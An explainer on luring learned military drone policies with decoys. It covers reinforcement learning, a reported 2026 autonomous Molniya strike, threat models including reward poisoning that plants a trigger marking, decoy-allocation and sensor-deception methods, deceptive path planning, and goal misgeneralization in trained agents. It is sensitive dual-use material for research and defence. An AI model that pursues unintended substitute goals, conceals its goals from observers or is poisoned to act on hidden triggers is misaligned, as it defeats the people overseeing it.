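# Luring a learned military drone policy with decoy targets

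## What a learned drone policy is and what luring it means

Luring a learned drone policy means drawing a drone to a place its opponent chose by showing it a decoy, a false target that resembles something it was trained to pursue. Suppose a drone has learned in a simulator to seek out missile launchers, which count as valuable targets, and to ignore ordinary lorries. As it flies along a wooded valley, its camera picks up a dummy launcher at the edge of a clearing. The drone turns towards the dummy, and a crew waiting a few hundred metres in front of it shoots the drone down or catches it in a net, largely intact. The crew drew the drone in by placing the dummy there, without breaking into its software or sending it a false command.

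Armies used decoys long before machine learning, but learning changes what the deceiver has to know. ARI, a US advocacy group, points out in a 2026 policy paper that older weapons with autonomous functions, such as the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems, run on if-then rules, so a given input produces a given output and engineers can trace why. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about the Harpy, an Israeli munition of the late 1980s that homes on radar signals and behaves predictably. Anyone who knows that a weapon homes on radar knows roughly what would draw it. But no engineer wrote down what a trained network will accept as a launcher, so its owner and its opponent both have to find out by testing it.

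### Policy, reward and value

A policy is the rule that turns what an agent observes into its next action. In the valley, the drone observes the current camera picture and readings such as speed and height, and its action is a small change of course or throttle. The policy is a neural network, in effect a very long formula whose adjustable numbers come from training, and it runs many times a second.

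Reinforcement learning sets those numbers by trial and error. The simulator gives the drone a score, called the reward, with perhaps 10 points for reaching a launcher, a small deduction for every minute of battery used and a large one for a crash. Training makes the drone more likely to repeat behaviour that earned high scores and less likely to repeat behaviour that earned low ones. All this happens before the mission. Over the valley the drone normally receives no score and acts on the habits it learned in training. The crew's dummy can therefore be worthless as a target, as long as it looks, through the drone's camera, like the things that were associated with reward in the simulator.

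Turning towards a distant launcher earns nothing in itself, so a drone that cared only about the next instant's reward would have no reason to turn. What training builds up is a sense of value, the total future reward expected from a situation, with later reward usually counted for less. For a policy π and a situation s, the usual definition is

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E means the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that lies five steps away counts for about 5.9 now. Some training methods keep an explicit estimate of value in a network of its own, while in others it shows only in what the policy does.

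The standard model behind these terms is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states (where the drone, the launchers and the crew are), actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the present state and action) and rewards. "Markov" means that predicting what comes next requires only the present state and action. The drone never sees the full state, which makes its problem a partially observable MDP. For example, it can't see that a launcher is a dummy, even though that fact is part of the state. A decoy exploits this gap by producing an observation that resembles one with high value in training, although the true state has little or negative value for the drone.

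Finally, the drone flies in a closed loop, so each action changes what it observes next. When a program that labels photographs mislabels one, the error doesn't affect the next photograph. But when the drone mistakes the dummy for a launcher and turns toward it, the dummy moves to the center of the image and grows larger, and a real launcher off to one side may slip out of view. A closer look may also expose the dummy and cause the drone to turn away. The crew needs the mistake to last only until the aircraft is within range, but tests on single images provide little evidence of whether it will last that long.

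### Three ways to build such a drone

Many drones that carry a neural network have not learned a policy in this full sense. Most commonly, the network only recognises objects. It marks the part of the image that looks like a launcher, and guidance code written by engineers flies the drone there. The overall policy is partly learned and partly written by hand. It has no reward or value estimate, and a decoy succeeds when the network mislabels it as a target.

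A second design joins a learned tracker to a distance controller. A person selects an object, the network finds it again in each new frame, and ordinary control code compares its apparent size with the size it should have. The drone moves closer if the object looks too small and backs off if it looks too big. Consumer drones that film their owners work this way. The weak point of this design is the distance estimate, and an opponent may be able to draw the drone closer without offering it a new target.

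In an end-to-end policy, reinforcement learning trains the whole path from observation to flight command. Of the three designs, only this one fits the account of reward and value above without adjustment, because the same training shapes both how the network recognizes objects and which ones it flies toward. It is also the hardest to inspect, because it has no separate list of targets to read.

### What is in use in late 2026

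Militaries already use recognisers and trackers in war, mostly with a person still choosing the target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an exiled Russian outlet's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that machine vision had until then been used on a large scale only in the last stage of an attack, where it locks on to a target that an operator has picked. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons from late 2026, describes the same function, in which the aircraft keeps heading for the chosen object, even a moving one, after jamming or terrain has cut the radio link. This closely resembles the consumer tracker, except that the controller flies the aircraft into the target.

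The institute adds that more expensive computing modules can also detect and classify possible targets. The mode of control determines who or what then decides to attack. With a human in the loop, an operator makes the final decision. With a human on the loop, the system selects and attacks targets while an operator watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes. The institute regards the move to this last mode as a single step that needs no new technology. The military reason it gives for the move is that, without a large communications network, only a drone that searches by itself can attack moving targets in a given area far behind the front. It also argues that large numbers of drones would make up for algorithms that are wrong a quarter of the time. A force that reasons this way will presumably also accept losing some drones to decoys.

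Ukraine is also moving toward drones that select their own targets. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an interview on a Ukrainian news site, reports that soldiers of the Khartiia brigade spoke in March about Bumblebee drones from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, which can pick out a target, lock on to it and strike it with or without a pilot. Meduza cites Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, on Ukrainian tests of such target-selecting systems in Crimea.

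Using public data from 2019 to 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues list the Russian Lancet, the Turkish Kargu and the Ukrainian Saker Scout as deployed. Their table covers systems with "unmanned or AI-centered capabilities", so a drone's inclusion does not establish that a network chooses its targets, or how that network was trained.

None of these accounts describes a strike drone with an end-to-end policy. The best-known flights of reinforcement-learned controllers were on race courses. In 2023 a team at the University of Zurich reported that a small racing drone had beaten human champions with a controller trained in simulation, but even that drone used a separate module to estimate its position from camera images. The theory of luring is therefore most developed for end-to-end policies, the design least used in the field.

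### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap Russian strike drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Ukrainian experts, officers and forensic investigators examined the wreckage and concluded that the drone had selected its final target without human input. According to Meduza's account of their findings, the Molniyas that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. The computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted. It held terrain images for keeping the drone on a programmed course, and code that, according to the experts, showed which kinds of target the system had learned to recognise.

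The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators directed the drone to that particular petrol station and that its software took over choosing the target on the final stretch. The software had reportedly been trained on propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching the station's tanks. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

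Most of the other coverage repeats the New York Times, so it cannot be used to check that paper's account. This includes Meduza, The Insider and Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. Ruberry passes on the experts' belief that these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. LB.ua states in its introduction that analysis of the debris showed the drone chose its own target, but does not say there whose analysis it was.

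Reports from before the strike are better evidence. On 1 July, InternetUA's *"Це поганий знак"* (2026) relayed a post in which Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, described a Molniya with no control antenna, "only a camera and a computer". Two days later, Kostenko's *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (2026) quoted him as saying that Russia had begun using the autonomous version on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia. In sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026), police and air-defence units report shooting down such drones near the city in late June.

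Sources outside the newspaper's investigation support the presence of autonomous Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia that summer, although they all come from one side in the war. It is less certain what the fatal drone did. A missing antenna suggests that no pilot was steering by radio, but a drone that flies to stored coordinates needs no antenna either. The claim that software made the choice rests on what Ukrainian officials and experts say about the code. Reporters saw and photographed two other drones, but the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in the article.

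If the account is right, the Molniya flew a programmed route to a petrol station that people had chosen, and its network selected only among the objects it detected there. A decoy could therefore have shifted the point of impact within that area, but could hardly have drawn the drone across the city. A decoy could lure a drone much further if the drone searched a whole district for moving vehicles.

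### What an attacker can change

A threat model describes what an attacker knows, wants and can change. Attacks on a learned drone policy differ mainly in what the attacker can change.

An attacker may alter the drone's observations without changing the scene itself, for instance by modifying the video before it reaches the network. Inputs with small, deliberate alterations that make a trained model misread them are called adversarial examples. Many laboratory attacks assume the attacker can alter any pixel, which an opponent on the ground could rarely do.

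An attacker can change objects in the world without any access to the drone, for example by placing a dummy launcher or a printed pattern that confuses a tracker. The attacker has to guess what the policy pursues, and the object has to keep working as the drone approaches and the light and angle change.

The attacker may also act through another agent's behaviour. A real, undisguised lorry could draw a pursuing drone along with it by speeding up, stopping or doubling back at the right moments. Researchers use the term "adversarial policy" for an opponent trained so that its ordinary moves make one particular policy fail.

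In reward poisoning, someone with access to the training process changes the reward scores long before the drone flies, so that it learns to value whatever the attacker chooses, such as a marking the attacker can later paint on anything. This requires the deepest access of the four, but the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the drone after training.

ARI gives a similar list of ways to exploit an enemy's reliance on autonomy: data poisoning, adversarial inputs, electronic warfare and behavioural manipulation. It groups them by military method rather than by point of entry, so electronic warfare, for example, includes jamming as well as false signals.

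How much the attacker knows also matters. A white-box attack uses knowledge of the model's internals, while a black-box attack works without it. The distinction is less clear in wartime, because drones get captured. The Ukrainian experts say they read a list of target types off a recovered computer, and an attacker with such a list no longer has to guess what the drone pursues.

### Luring, hiding, jamming and takeover

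A decoy works by making the drone's recogniser report a launcher where there is none. Camouflage relies on the opposite error, a missed launcher. It protects the launcher but doesn't control where the drone goes next, as luring does. Evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. For example, an experiment in which a patterned cloth makes a detector overlook a vehicle doesn't show whether any pattern would make a drone fly to an empty field. A defender would want both, with the real launcher under a net and the dummy in plain sight.

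Jamming covers a radio link or a satellite-navigation signal with noise. It can stop a drone that depends on either, but it does not direct the drone anywhere else, and it is much less effective once the drone needs no link. Beskrestnov warned on 3 July that drone detectors no longer save people, and Molfar Intelligence Institute says onboard homing cancels out the jammers around a protected object. False satellite signals can bring a drone to a place the attacker chooses, but they fall outside luring as defined here because they corrupt the drone's estimate of its position and give it nothing to pursue. Navigation by terrain images, which the institute describes on several Russian weapons, also makes false signals less effective.

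A lured drone still follows its own policy, which works as it did after training. Taking over the controls is different because the attacker sends the drone commands or replaces its software, so the owner's policy no longer decides what it does. Luring resembles prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a language model reads, in that both leave the software unchanged. This also makes luring hard to spot afterwards, because a flight log would show a working network that detected a launcher and flew to it.

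## How a decoy changes the choice of a policy that maximises value

A one-way strike drone sees two objects and can fly to only one of them. A real launcher, worth 10 points, is 8 steps away, and a decoy is 5 steps away. Each step multiplies a target's value by 0.95, so the launcher is worth 10 × 0.95⁸, or about 6.63, now. If the decoy appears to be worth d points, it is worth d × 0.95⁵, or about 0.774d, now. The drone flies to the decoy when 0.774d is greater than 6.63, so d must be greater than about 8.57. Because the decoy is three steps closer, the drone can choose it even if it looks somewhat less valuable than the launcher.

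### Distance, discount and the threshold

For a real target worth R at n steps and a decoy at m steps, the decoy wins if it appears to be worth more than

R × γ^(n−m),

where γ is the discount per step. Only the difference between the two distances matters. A decoy at 105 steps competes with a launcher at 108 on the same terms as in the example. The table gives the threshold for a launcher worth 10 at a distance of 8 steps.

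| Distance to the decoy | γ = 0.90 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 5.31 | 7.35 | 9.41 |
| 5 steps | 7.29 | 8.57 | 9.70 |
| 8 steps | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 11 steps | 13.72 | 11.66 | 10.31 |

When the discount factor γ is 0.99, a decoy has to look almost as valuable as the launcher, even if it is much closer. When γ is 0.90, a mediocre decoy is enough if it is near. A deduction for battery use also favours the nearer object. A decoy farther away than the launcher has to look more valuable than the launcher, so a faithful copy won't work.

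The threshold can also be expressed as a probability. If the drone multiplies a launcher's worth by the probability that the object is a launcher, and assigns the real launcher a probability of 100%, it must assign the dummy about 86% before it turns towards it.

The threshold can change as the drone moves. Suppose the launcher and the decoy lie in opposite directions. After one step towards the decoy, the decoy is 4 steps away and the launcher 9, and the threshold drops from 8.57 to 7.74. After three steps it is 6.30. The early choice therefore reinforces itself, and a decoy that looks less valuable from close up may still hold the drone, provided its apparent worth falls more slowly than the threshold. If the decoy is on the direct route to the launcher, the launcher remains three steps farther away than the decoy, so the threshold stays at 8.57.

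### Placing decoys on a limited budget

Real terrain has many routes and several targets, and a drone doesn't always end up where it steers. In *Optimal Decoy Resource Allocation for Proactive Defense in Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2023) worked out how to spread a limited amount of false value over several sites under such conditions. They designed the method for computer networks, where an intruder moves from machine to machine, but also tested it on a robot crossing a grid. They call the intruder the attacker and the party that places decoys the defender. For the drone, the defender is the crew waiting by the dummy. Below, "the agent" means whoever the decoys are meant to lure.

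The agent's problem is an MDP with a set of real targets. The defender has a list of sites where decoys can stand and gives each site s a number y(s), which is the reward the agent will expect there. These numbers can't be negative, and their sum can't exceed a budget h. The agent then plans with a perceived reward:

R^y(s, a) = y(s) if y(s) > 0, and R(s, a) otherwise.

The defender sets the apparent reward at each site with a decoy, and the true reward R applies everywhere else. The agent can't tell the two apart. Reaching a decoy ends the attempt, just as reaching a real target does. The defender may also increase the penalty for certain moves, which in a network could mean making a machine harder to break into.

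The defender scores 1 when the agent arrives at a decoy and 0 otherwise. Writing V₁ for the defender's value and V₂ for the agent's, the problem is to

maximise V₁(π\*) over y, where π\* is a policy that maximises V₂ under the perceived reward R^y.

The defender's problem has two levels because, for each allocation, the defender must also work out how the agent would respond. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits first and a follower then chooses its best response.

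### Why the problem is hard, and a way round it

Two-level problems of this kind are NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case without the computing time growing extremely fast as the case gets larger. In the worked example, the route stays the same as the decoy's apparent worth rises from 5 to 8.5, then changes completely at 8.6. These sudden jumps are one source of difficulty, because the defender's payoff is flat between them and small adjustments don't show which direction would improve it. With several decoys, adding value at one site can also draw the agent away from another where it would have been caught anyway.

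Ma and colleagues fix the decoy sites in advance, which simplifies the problem. The defender's payoff then depends only on the agent's route, and the allocated amounts affect the payoff only by changing that route. The task is to find, among the policies that some allocation within the budget would make best for the agent, the one that ends at a decoy most often. That set of policies has an awkward shape and no short description, so the method approaches it by alternating two operations.

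Policy improvement adjusts the agent's current policy to raise the defender's payoff, giving each action a probability that grows with the payoff the defender can expect after it. The result is a policy the defender would like the agent to follow, but there may be no affordable set of decoys that would make an agent behave that way. For example, the policy may steer around a real target where an actual agent would collect the reward.

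The other operation uses inverse reinforcement learning, which normally infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. It treats the wished-for policy as if an expert had demonstrated it, and looks for decoy values within the budget that bring the agent's own best behaviour as close to that policy as possible. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, applied to the paths the agent might take. The policy that the agent would actually follow under those decoy values then goes into the next round of improvement. The loop stops when the defender's value hardly changes from one round to the next.

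The outcome is a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the allocation won't improve it but a very different allocation might. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend starting from several initial policies and keeping the best result. In their grid tests, the different initial policies led to similar values. If the sites can also be chosen, the simplest approach is to repeat the calculation for every combination of sites, which soon becomes impractical.

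### What the decoys did on the grid

The main test used a 6-by-6 grid. The agent moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Some cells contain sensors, and entering one ends the attempt in failure. A real target is worth 1, and the defender has a budget of 4. Ma and colleagues tried two pairs of decoy sites. Ignoring the sensors, one pair is 5 and 7 moves from the start, and the other is 4 and 6 moves from it.

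| Decoy sites | Result | No decoy value | Decoys only | Decoys and costlier moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farther pair | Agent reaches a real target | 98.98% | 9.9% | 8.6% |
| Farther pair | Defender's value | under 0.00001 | 0.3877 | 0.394 |
| Nearer pair | Agent reaches a real target | 98.97% | 3.99% | 0.286% |
| Nearer pair | Defender's value | under 0.00001 | 0.6991 | 0.7301 |

The nearer pair of decoys worked better with lower apparent values, about 1.14 and 1.00, against 2.02 and 1.83 for the farther pair. This fits the threshold rule, but it also points to a difficulty in applying the result to physical decoys. At the farther sites, each decoy had to look about twice as valuable as a real target. In the model, the defender can add apparent value at any site. A physical dummy that passes perfectly for a launcher is worth only one launcher to the drone, and a decoy could be worth more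 only if it imitated something the policy values more highly.

Ma and colleagues describe the defender's value as the probability that the agent reaches a decoy, but their formula discounts it, so an arrival at step k counts as γ^k. With γ at 0.95, an agent certain to reach a decoy after ten steps would give the defender a value of only 0.60. The value equals the probability when γ is 1 and is otherwise a lower limit on it. Runs that reach a real target can't also end at a decoy, so subtracting their share from 100% gives an upper limit. The chance of reaching a decoy is therefore between 39% and 90% for the farther pair and between 70% and 96% for the nearer pair.

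The figures show clearly that the decoys protected the real targets. They show less clearly how often the agent went where the defender wanted it to go, because some runs may have ended at a sensor. This gap matters for luring, because a crew waiting beside a dummy gains nothing from a drone that crashes elsewhere, even if the real launcher survives.

Two further tests gave similar results. On a 10 by 10 grid, arrivals at real targets fell from 82.43% to 5.1%, and the calculation took 186 seconds instead of 23. In a small model of a computer network, arrivals fell from 60.33% to 8.63%. In all of these tests, the agent computed its best response to the perceived reward without using a neural network. The results therefore describe what a perfect maximiser would do with false information, and a trained drone may come close to that or fall well short of it.

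### Leading a robot astray through its sensors

Ma and colleagues assume that the agent always knows which cell it is in. *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability* (Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen, 2025) drops that assumption. In its opening example, an intruding ground robot navigates by coloured beacons, and the defender swaps some of the colours before the robot sets out. The robot tries to reach a protected area but arrives at a guard tower instead. Like false satellite signals, the swap is not luring in the strict sense. The model is still useful here because a decoy also works through observations, and because it shows how few observations a defender may need to change.

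The model is a partially observable MDP in which several positions can emit the same observation. A finite-state controller with a small memory drives the robot. One rule picks an action from the current memory and observation, and another updates the memory. The robot doesn't calculate value or replan as it moves. A trained policy is fixed in much the same sense once its owner stops updating it, whatever reward it was trained on.

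The defender chooses an alteration, a rule that replaces each observation o with another, α(o), or leaves it alone. Each replacement has a cost, and the total must stay within a budget. The decoy goal is fixed from the start. For any single alteration it is easy to calculate how often the robot will end up there. One combines the robot's position and memory into a joint state q and solves the equations

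z(q) = Σ T(q, q′) z(q′),

where T is the probability of passing from q to q′ under that alteration and z is the chance of eventually reaching the decoy goal, set to 1 at the goal itself. The difficulty lies in the number of alterations. With eight possible observations, one of which the defender must leave alone because the robot knows where it starts, there are already about two million.

Rahmani and colleagues prove that choosing the best alteration is NP-hard by showing that it contains the knapsack problem. In that problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the goal is to pack the most valuable selection that a bag of limited capacity will hold. Their artificial world has one state for each item, which the robot enters with a probability proportional to the item's value. The robot goes on to safety if it reads the state correctly, but takes the wrong action and goes to the decoy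 goal if the defender has altered the reading. Altering a reading uses an amount of the budget equal to the item's weight, and the total budget equals the bag's capacity. The best alteration therefore changes the readings for exactly the items in the best packing, so a fast method for finding it would also solve the knapsack problem quickly.

In their small example, five items weigh 1 to 5 and have values of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and the bag holds a weight of 7. The best selection weighs 1, 2 and 4 and is worth 100, and the solver altered the readings for those three items. The NP-hardness proof doesn't give much assurance that robots are safe, however, because it concerns the worst cases as problems grow, and a particular robot in a particular building may be easy to mislead.

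To find solutions in practice, they write the task as a mixed-integer linear program, which commercial solvers can handle efficiently. The variable x is 1 if the defender replaces one observation with another and 0 if not, and z is the chance of reaching the decoy goal from a given situation. The equations contain the product of x and z, which a linear program doesn't allow, so they replace it with a new variable l that must be at least 0, at most z, at most x, and at least z − (1 − x). These constraints make l equal to z when x is 1 and to 0 when x is 0.

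The experiments put the robot on a 5 by 5 grid with a hazardous cell in the middle as the decoy goal. Seven range sensors gave it partial information about its position, and its moves went astray one time in five. Without interference, it reached its proper goal with an undiscounted probability of 0.915 and the hazard with a probability of 0.085. Changing one observation raised the probability of reaching the hazard to 0.720. A budget of two changes raised it to 0.861 and a budget of three to 0.862, and it levelled off at 0.864. Most of the increase came from the best single change, which sent the robot the wrong way at an early turning point. On a 45 by 45 grid with the same layout, the program had more than 1.6 million variables.

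### What the defender has to know

Both models assume the defender knows a great deal. In Ma and colleagues' model, the defender knows the real targets and what each is worth to the agent, and in Rahmani and colleagues' model, the defender knows the robot's whole controller. In war, a defender might learn some of this from a captured computer, as in Zaporizhzhia, but would often have to infer it from watching flights. The designers' stated purpose is a poor substitute for this knowledge, because a trained policy may pursue a different goal from the one they intended.

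An agent that knows it is being watched can also make its goal harder to infer. In *Deceptive Path Planning*, Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025) model a moving attacker with a private destination and a defender who must guess it to place resources. At equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, the attacker randomly mixes direct routes with detours so that its movements reveal less about its destination. A defender who treats each flight as a reliable sign of the drone's goal would put the decoys in the wrong places.

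How much reward is lost through such concealment depends on the setting. Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, simulated a network of five agents, some doing important work and the rest serving as decoys. An observer used inverse reinforcement learning to work out which were which. With one real agent in the group and no deception, one version of the observer identified it in all 100 runs. With moderate deception it never did, but with much stronger deception it was right 42 times, so more deception did not always conceal more. The group kept at least 98% of the reward it could have earned without deception. Part of the reason may be that the decoy agents' rewards were only 1% of the real agents', so odd behaviour by the decoys barely reduced the total. A drone flying alone has no decoy agents, so any reward lost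 to a detour would be its own.

A defender who can't find out what the agent believes can plan for a range of possibilities. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) considers a defender who doesn't know where an intruder expects to meet detectors. The defender draws many possible beliefs at random, calculates the intruder's best route under each, and chooses the protection that does best on average. A defender could use the same method without knowing how much a drone values a decoy. This would mean solving many planning problems instead of one, and the chosen placement would rarely be ideal for the drone that arrived.

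### Agents that plan imperfectly

Ma and colleagues assume that the agent finds its best policy and that, when two policies are equally good for it, it follows the one the defender prefers. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, give an example in which the defender's result depends entirely on how the agent breaks such a tie. One route across a 4 by 4 grid leads to a goal worth 3. Another leads to a goal worth 2 and passes a cell where the defender may add up to 1 point. If the defender adds the full point, both routes are worth 3 to the agent, and the defender gets everything or nothing depending on which one the agent takes. The same thing happens in the worked example when the decoy appears to be worth exactly 8.57.

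The remedy is to allocate slightly more to the decoys than the minimum needed. Wu and colleagues look for an allocation well inside the range that produces the desired response, and call its distance from the edge of that range the margin. On a grid much like the one with the farther decoys, the defender's best achievable payoff was 0.433. The ordinary method allocated 1.946 and 1.774 to the two decoys, and the cautious method allocated 2.122 and 1.869. If the agent accepts any plan within 0.001 of its best, the defender's worst-case payoff is 0.107 with the ordinary allocation and 0.379 with the cautious one.

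The margin in that test was 0.087, on a scale where a real target is worth 1. The defender loses nothing as long as the agent's errors in judging the two decoys add up to less than the margin. A camera judging a dummy from the air in changing light could easily be off by more than that. The margin depends heavily on the layout, though, and was 1.333 in a model of a computer network.

Wu and colleagues also tested agents that sometimes choose worse actions, with a parameter τ setting how erratic they are. At τ = 0.01, the cautious allocation still gave the defender a payoff of 0.429, against 0.335 for the ordinary one. At τ = 0.1, the payoff on this grid fell to about 0.001 under both, and a defender who knew τ in advance could do hardly any better. Some of that drop may be an artefact of the model, which rewards the agent for unpredictability at every step. If that bonus is large enough,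 the agent earns more reward by wandering than by reaching any destination.

None of this describes a trained network's mistakes very well. The model's erratic agents err at random, and err less when more is at stake. A network tends to repeat the same mistake in the same situation, so a decoy that fails once may fail every time, and one that works may keep working far below the calculated threshold. Testing the policy itself is a better way to predict which will happen than calculating what an ideal planner would do.

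### Suspicion and repeated encounters

This literature has long assumed that the agent can't recognise a decoy. In *Decoy Allocation Games on Graphs with Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020), the attacker's model of the game contains no decoys. This is a stronger assumption than that the decoys are good copies, because an agent that knows decoys exist may act differently even when it can't tell which targets are decoys. Doubt about targets can also serve as a defence.

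An agent that reasons about the defender's motives is harder to fool. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) models a defender who knows which of several assets is real and divides limited resources among them, while an attacker watches and revises its beliefs. Resources assigned to a false asset make it look important but leave the real one less protected, so the defender deceives only when this improves the final result. In the valley, a crew that guards its dummy convincingly has fewer people left to guard the launcher.

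Most of these models also cover only a single encounter. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, study repeated encounters with the roles reversed, so that a moving agent tries to hide its destination from an observer. The observer begins with a model trained on honest routes and updates it after each episode using the full route and the true destination. Deception methods designed for one encounter became much less effective against this observer. A deceiver that adjusted after each episode did better but kept falling behind, because it was always responding to the observer's previous model. Their own method anticipates how the observer will learn, and it kept up the deception in grid worlds.

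For decoys, the corresponding learner is the force that owns the drones. It could retrain them after losses, but only if it found out that the targets were false. Cao and colleagues' observer receives the truth after every episode, but a drone that a crew shoots down beside a dummy may send no data back, and its owner may even count the flight as a hit.

### When both sides revise their beliefs

In *Cyber Deception for Mission Surveillance via Hypergame-Theoretic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wan, Cho and colleagues (2026) let both sides learn during the same mission. In their simulation, 15 drones survey an area of 25 cells while 5 "honey drones" fly with them as bait. An attacker on the ground tries to disable drones by flooding them with network traffic. It picks targets by the strength of their radio signals, because more of its traffic will reach a drone with a strong signal. The honey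 drones transmit more strongly than the others, run deliberately vulnerable software and report every attack. Here drones lure the attacker, and signal strength plays the part that perceived reward plays in Ma and colleagues' model.

The study uses a hypergame, a game in which each side acts on its own and possibly mistaken picture of what is going on. The defender chooses among ten signal levels and the attacker among ten bands of signal strength to target. Each side keeps count of what the other has done and derives its beliefs from the record. It then scores each of its options as

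(1 − g) × (payoff expected from its beliefs) + g × (payoff if the opponent does its worst),

where g is its uncertainty. At the outset g is 1, so both sides prepare for the worst. The defender's uncertainty shrinks exponentially as the honey drones report attacks. The attacker's shrinks as its attacks succeed, and shrinks faster if it is good at detecting deception. Every attack on a honey drone therefore protects a working drone and also teaches the defender something.

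Wan and colleagues ran each scenario 100 times to compare defences that used these scores, reinforcement learning, or a hybrid in which the scores guide the learner's early choices. The hybrid completed more than 95% of the mission's tasks against an attacker that never changed its strategy, but fewer against attackers that adapted. An attacker using hypergame scores generally did the most damage. Honey drones with a fixed signal did well compared with defences that used no bait. But after enough training, defences that varied the signal generally kept more drones working, and the hybrid performed up to twice as well on the mission as the defences without bait.

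In Ma and colleagues' grid, the defender can calculate a good allocation once and leave it in place. Here, the right signal strength for the decoy depends on what the attacker has already learned, and the defender has to weigh it against the battery power that a strong signal uses. If the strength stays constant, the attacker can exploit that pattern.

The attacker's learning is limited. Its skill at detecting deception is a random number between 0 and 0.5 that affects only how quickly its uncertainty falls. The attacker never inspects a suspicious drone and rules it out as a target, as a camera-guided drone might in effect do on a close approach. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the defender's estimate of the attacker's uncertainty depends on knowing when and for how long the attacker has been exposed to the system. They flew no physical drones, and they warn that the settings found in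 simulation won't transfer directly to real missions.

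## What a trained policy pursues, and how training can be corrupted

Designers can't reliably predict what a drone will pursue from the reward they chose, because training strengthens any behaviour that scores well, whatever the reason. Suppose every launcher in the simulator stood at the end of a dirt track. A policy that looks for launchers would earn the same reward as one that flies to the ends of tracks, so training would not favour the one the designers intended. The two policies would behave differently only when the drone came to a track with no launcher, or to a launcher that wasn't on a track.

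### The cheese and the corner

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced this effect on purpose in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes with varying layouts, but always put the cheese in the top-right corner. When they later put it elsewhere, the mouse navigated to the corner and ignored the cheese. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in new conditions competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. It differs from a failure of skill, in which the agent gets stuck or wanders. An opponent can more easily lure a drone that flies well towards the wrong thing than one that wanders.

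This can happen only if training varies enough to teach real skill, because otherwise the agent may only memorise a series of moves. Some other feature, such as the corner, must also accompany the reward in training but stop reliably doing so later. Even then, the agent may learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues expect it to learn the substitute goal when that goal is easier to learn or yields reward more often.

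In their other tests, agents pursued different kinds of substitutes. An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 tests. Another agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which took one key, and keys were scarce in training. When keys became plentiful, it collected keys it didn't need before opening the remaining chests. A drone might likewise learn to pursue something that led to targets in training, such as fresh vehicle tracks.

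An agent may also reach an object without seeking it. In the game CoinRun, the training levels always had a coin at the right-hand end. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that when the coin was placed randomly, an agent trained this way got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent was heading for the end of the level and picked up coins on its way. Similarly, a crew that counts the drones passing over its dummy could overrate the dummy if some of them were flying that way anyway.

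### What decided the agent's choice

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these maze agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. During its training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. They ran the agent in about 5,000 mazes with the cheese outside that region, each with a "decision square" where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. It had therefore learned something about both the cheese and the corner, and which of them determined its route varied from maze to maze.

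Mini and colleagues tested whether they could predict the agent's choice from three distances. One was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the other two were the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured in steps and in a straight line. They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. Its predictions were right in 82.4% of mazes, against 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The larger any of the three distances was, the less likely the agent was to go for the cheese.

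Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice even after they had allowed for the length of the route. This is surprising because walls can make the route to a nearby piece of cheese very long, and an agent that maximised discounted reward would generally be influenced only by the number of steps. The evidence is fairly weak, however. Leaving straight-line distance out of the prediction lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%, and the researchers are more cautious about its influence than about that of the step count. When they repeated the analysis on 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, including this one, straight-line distance had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

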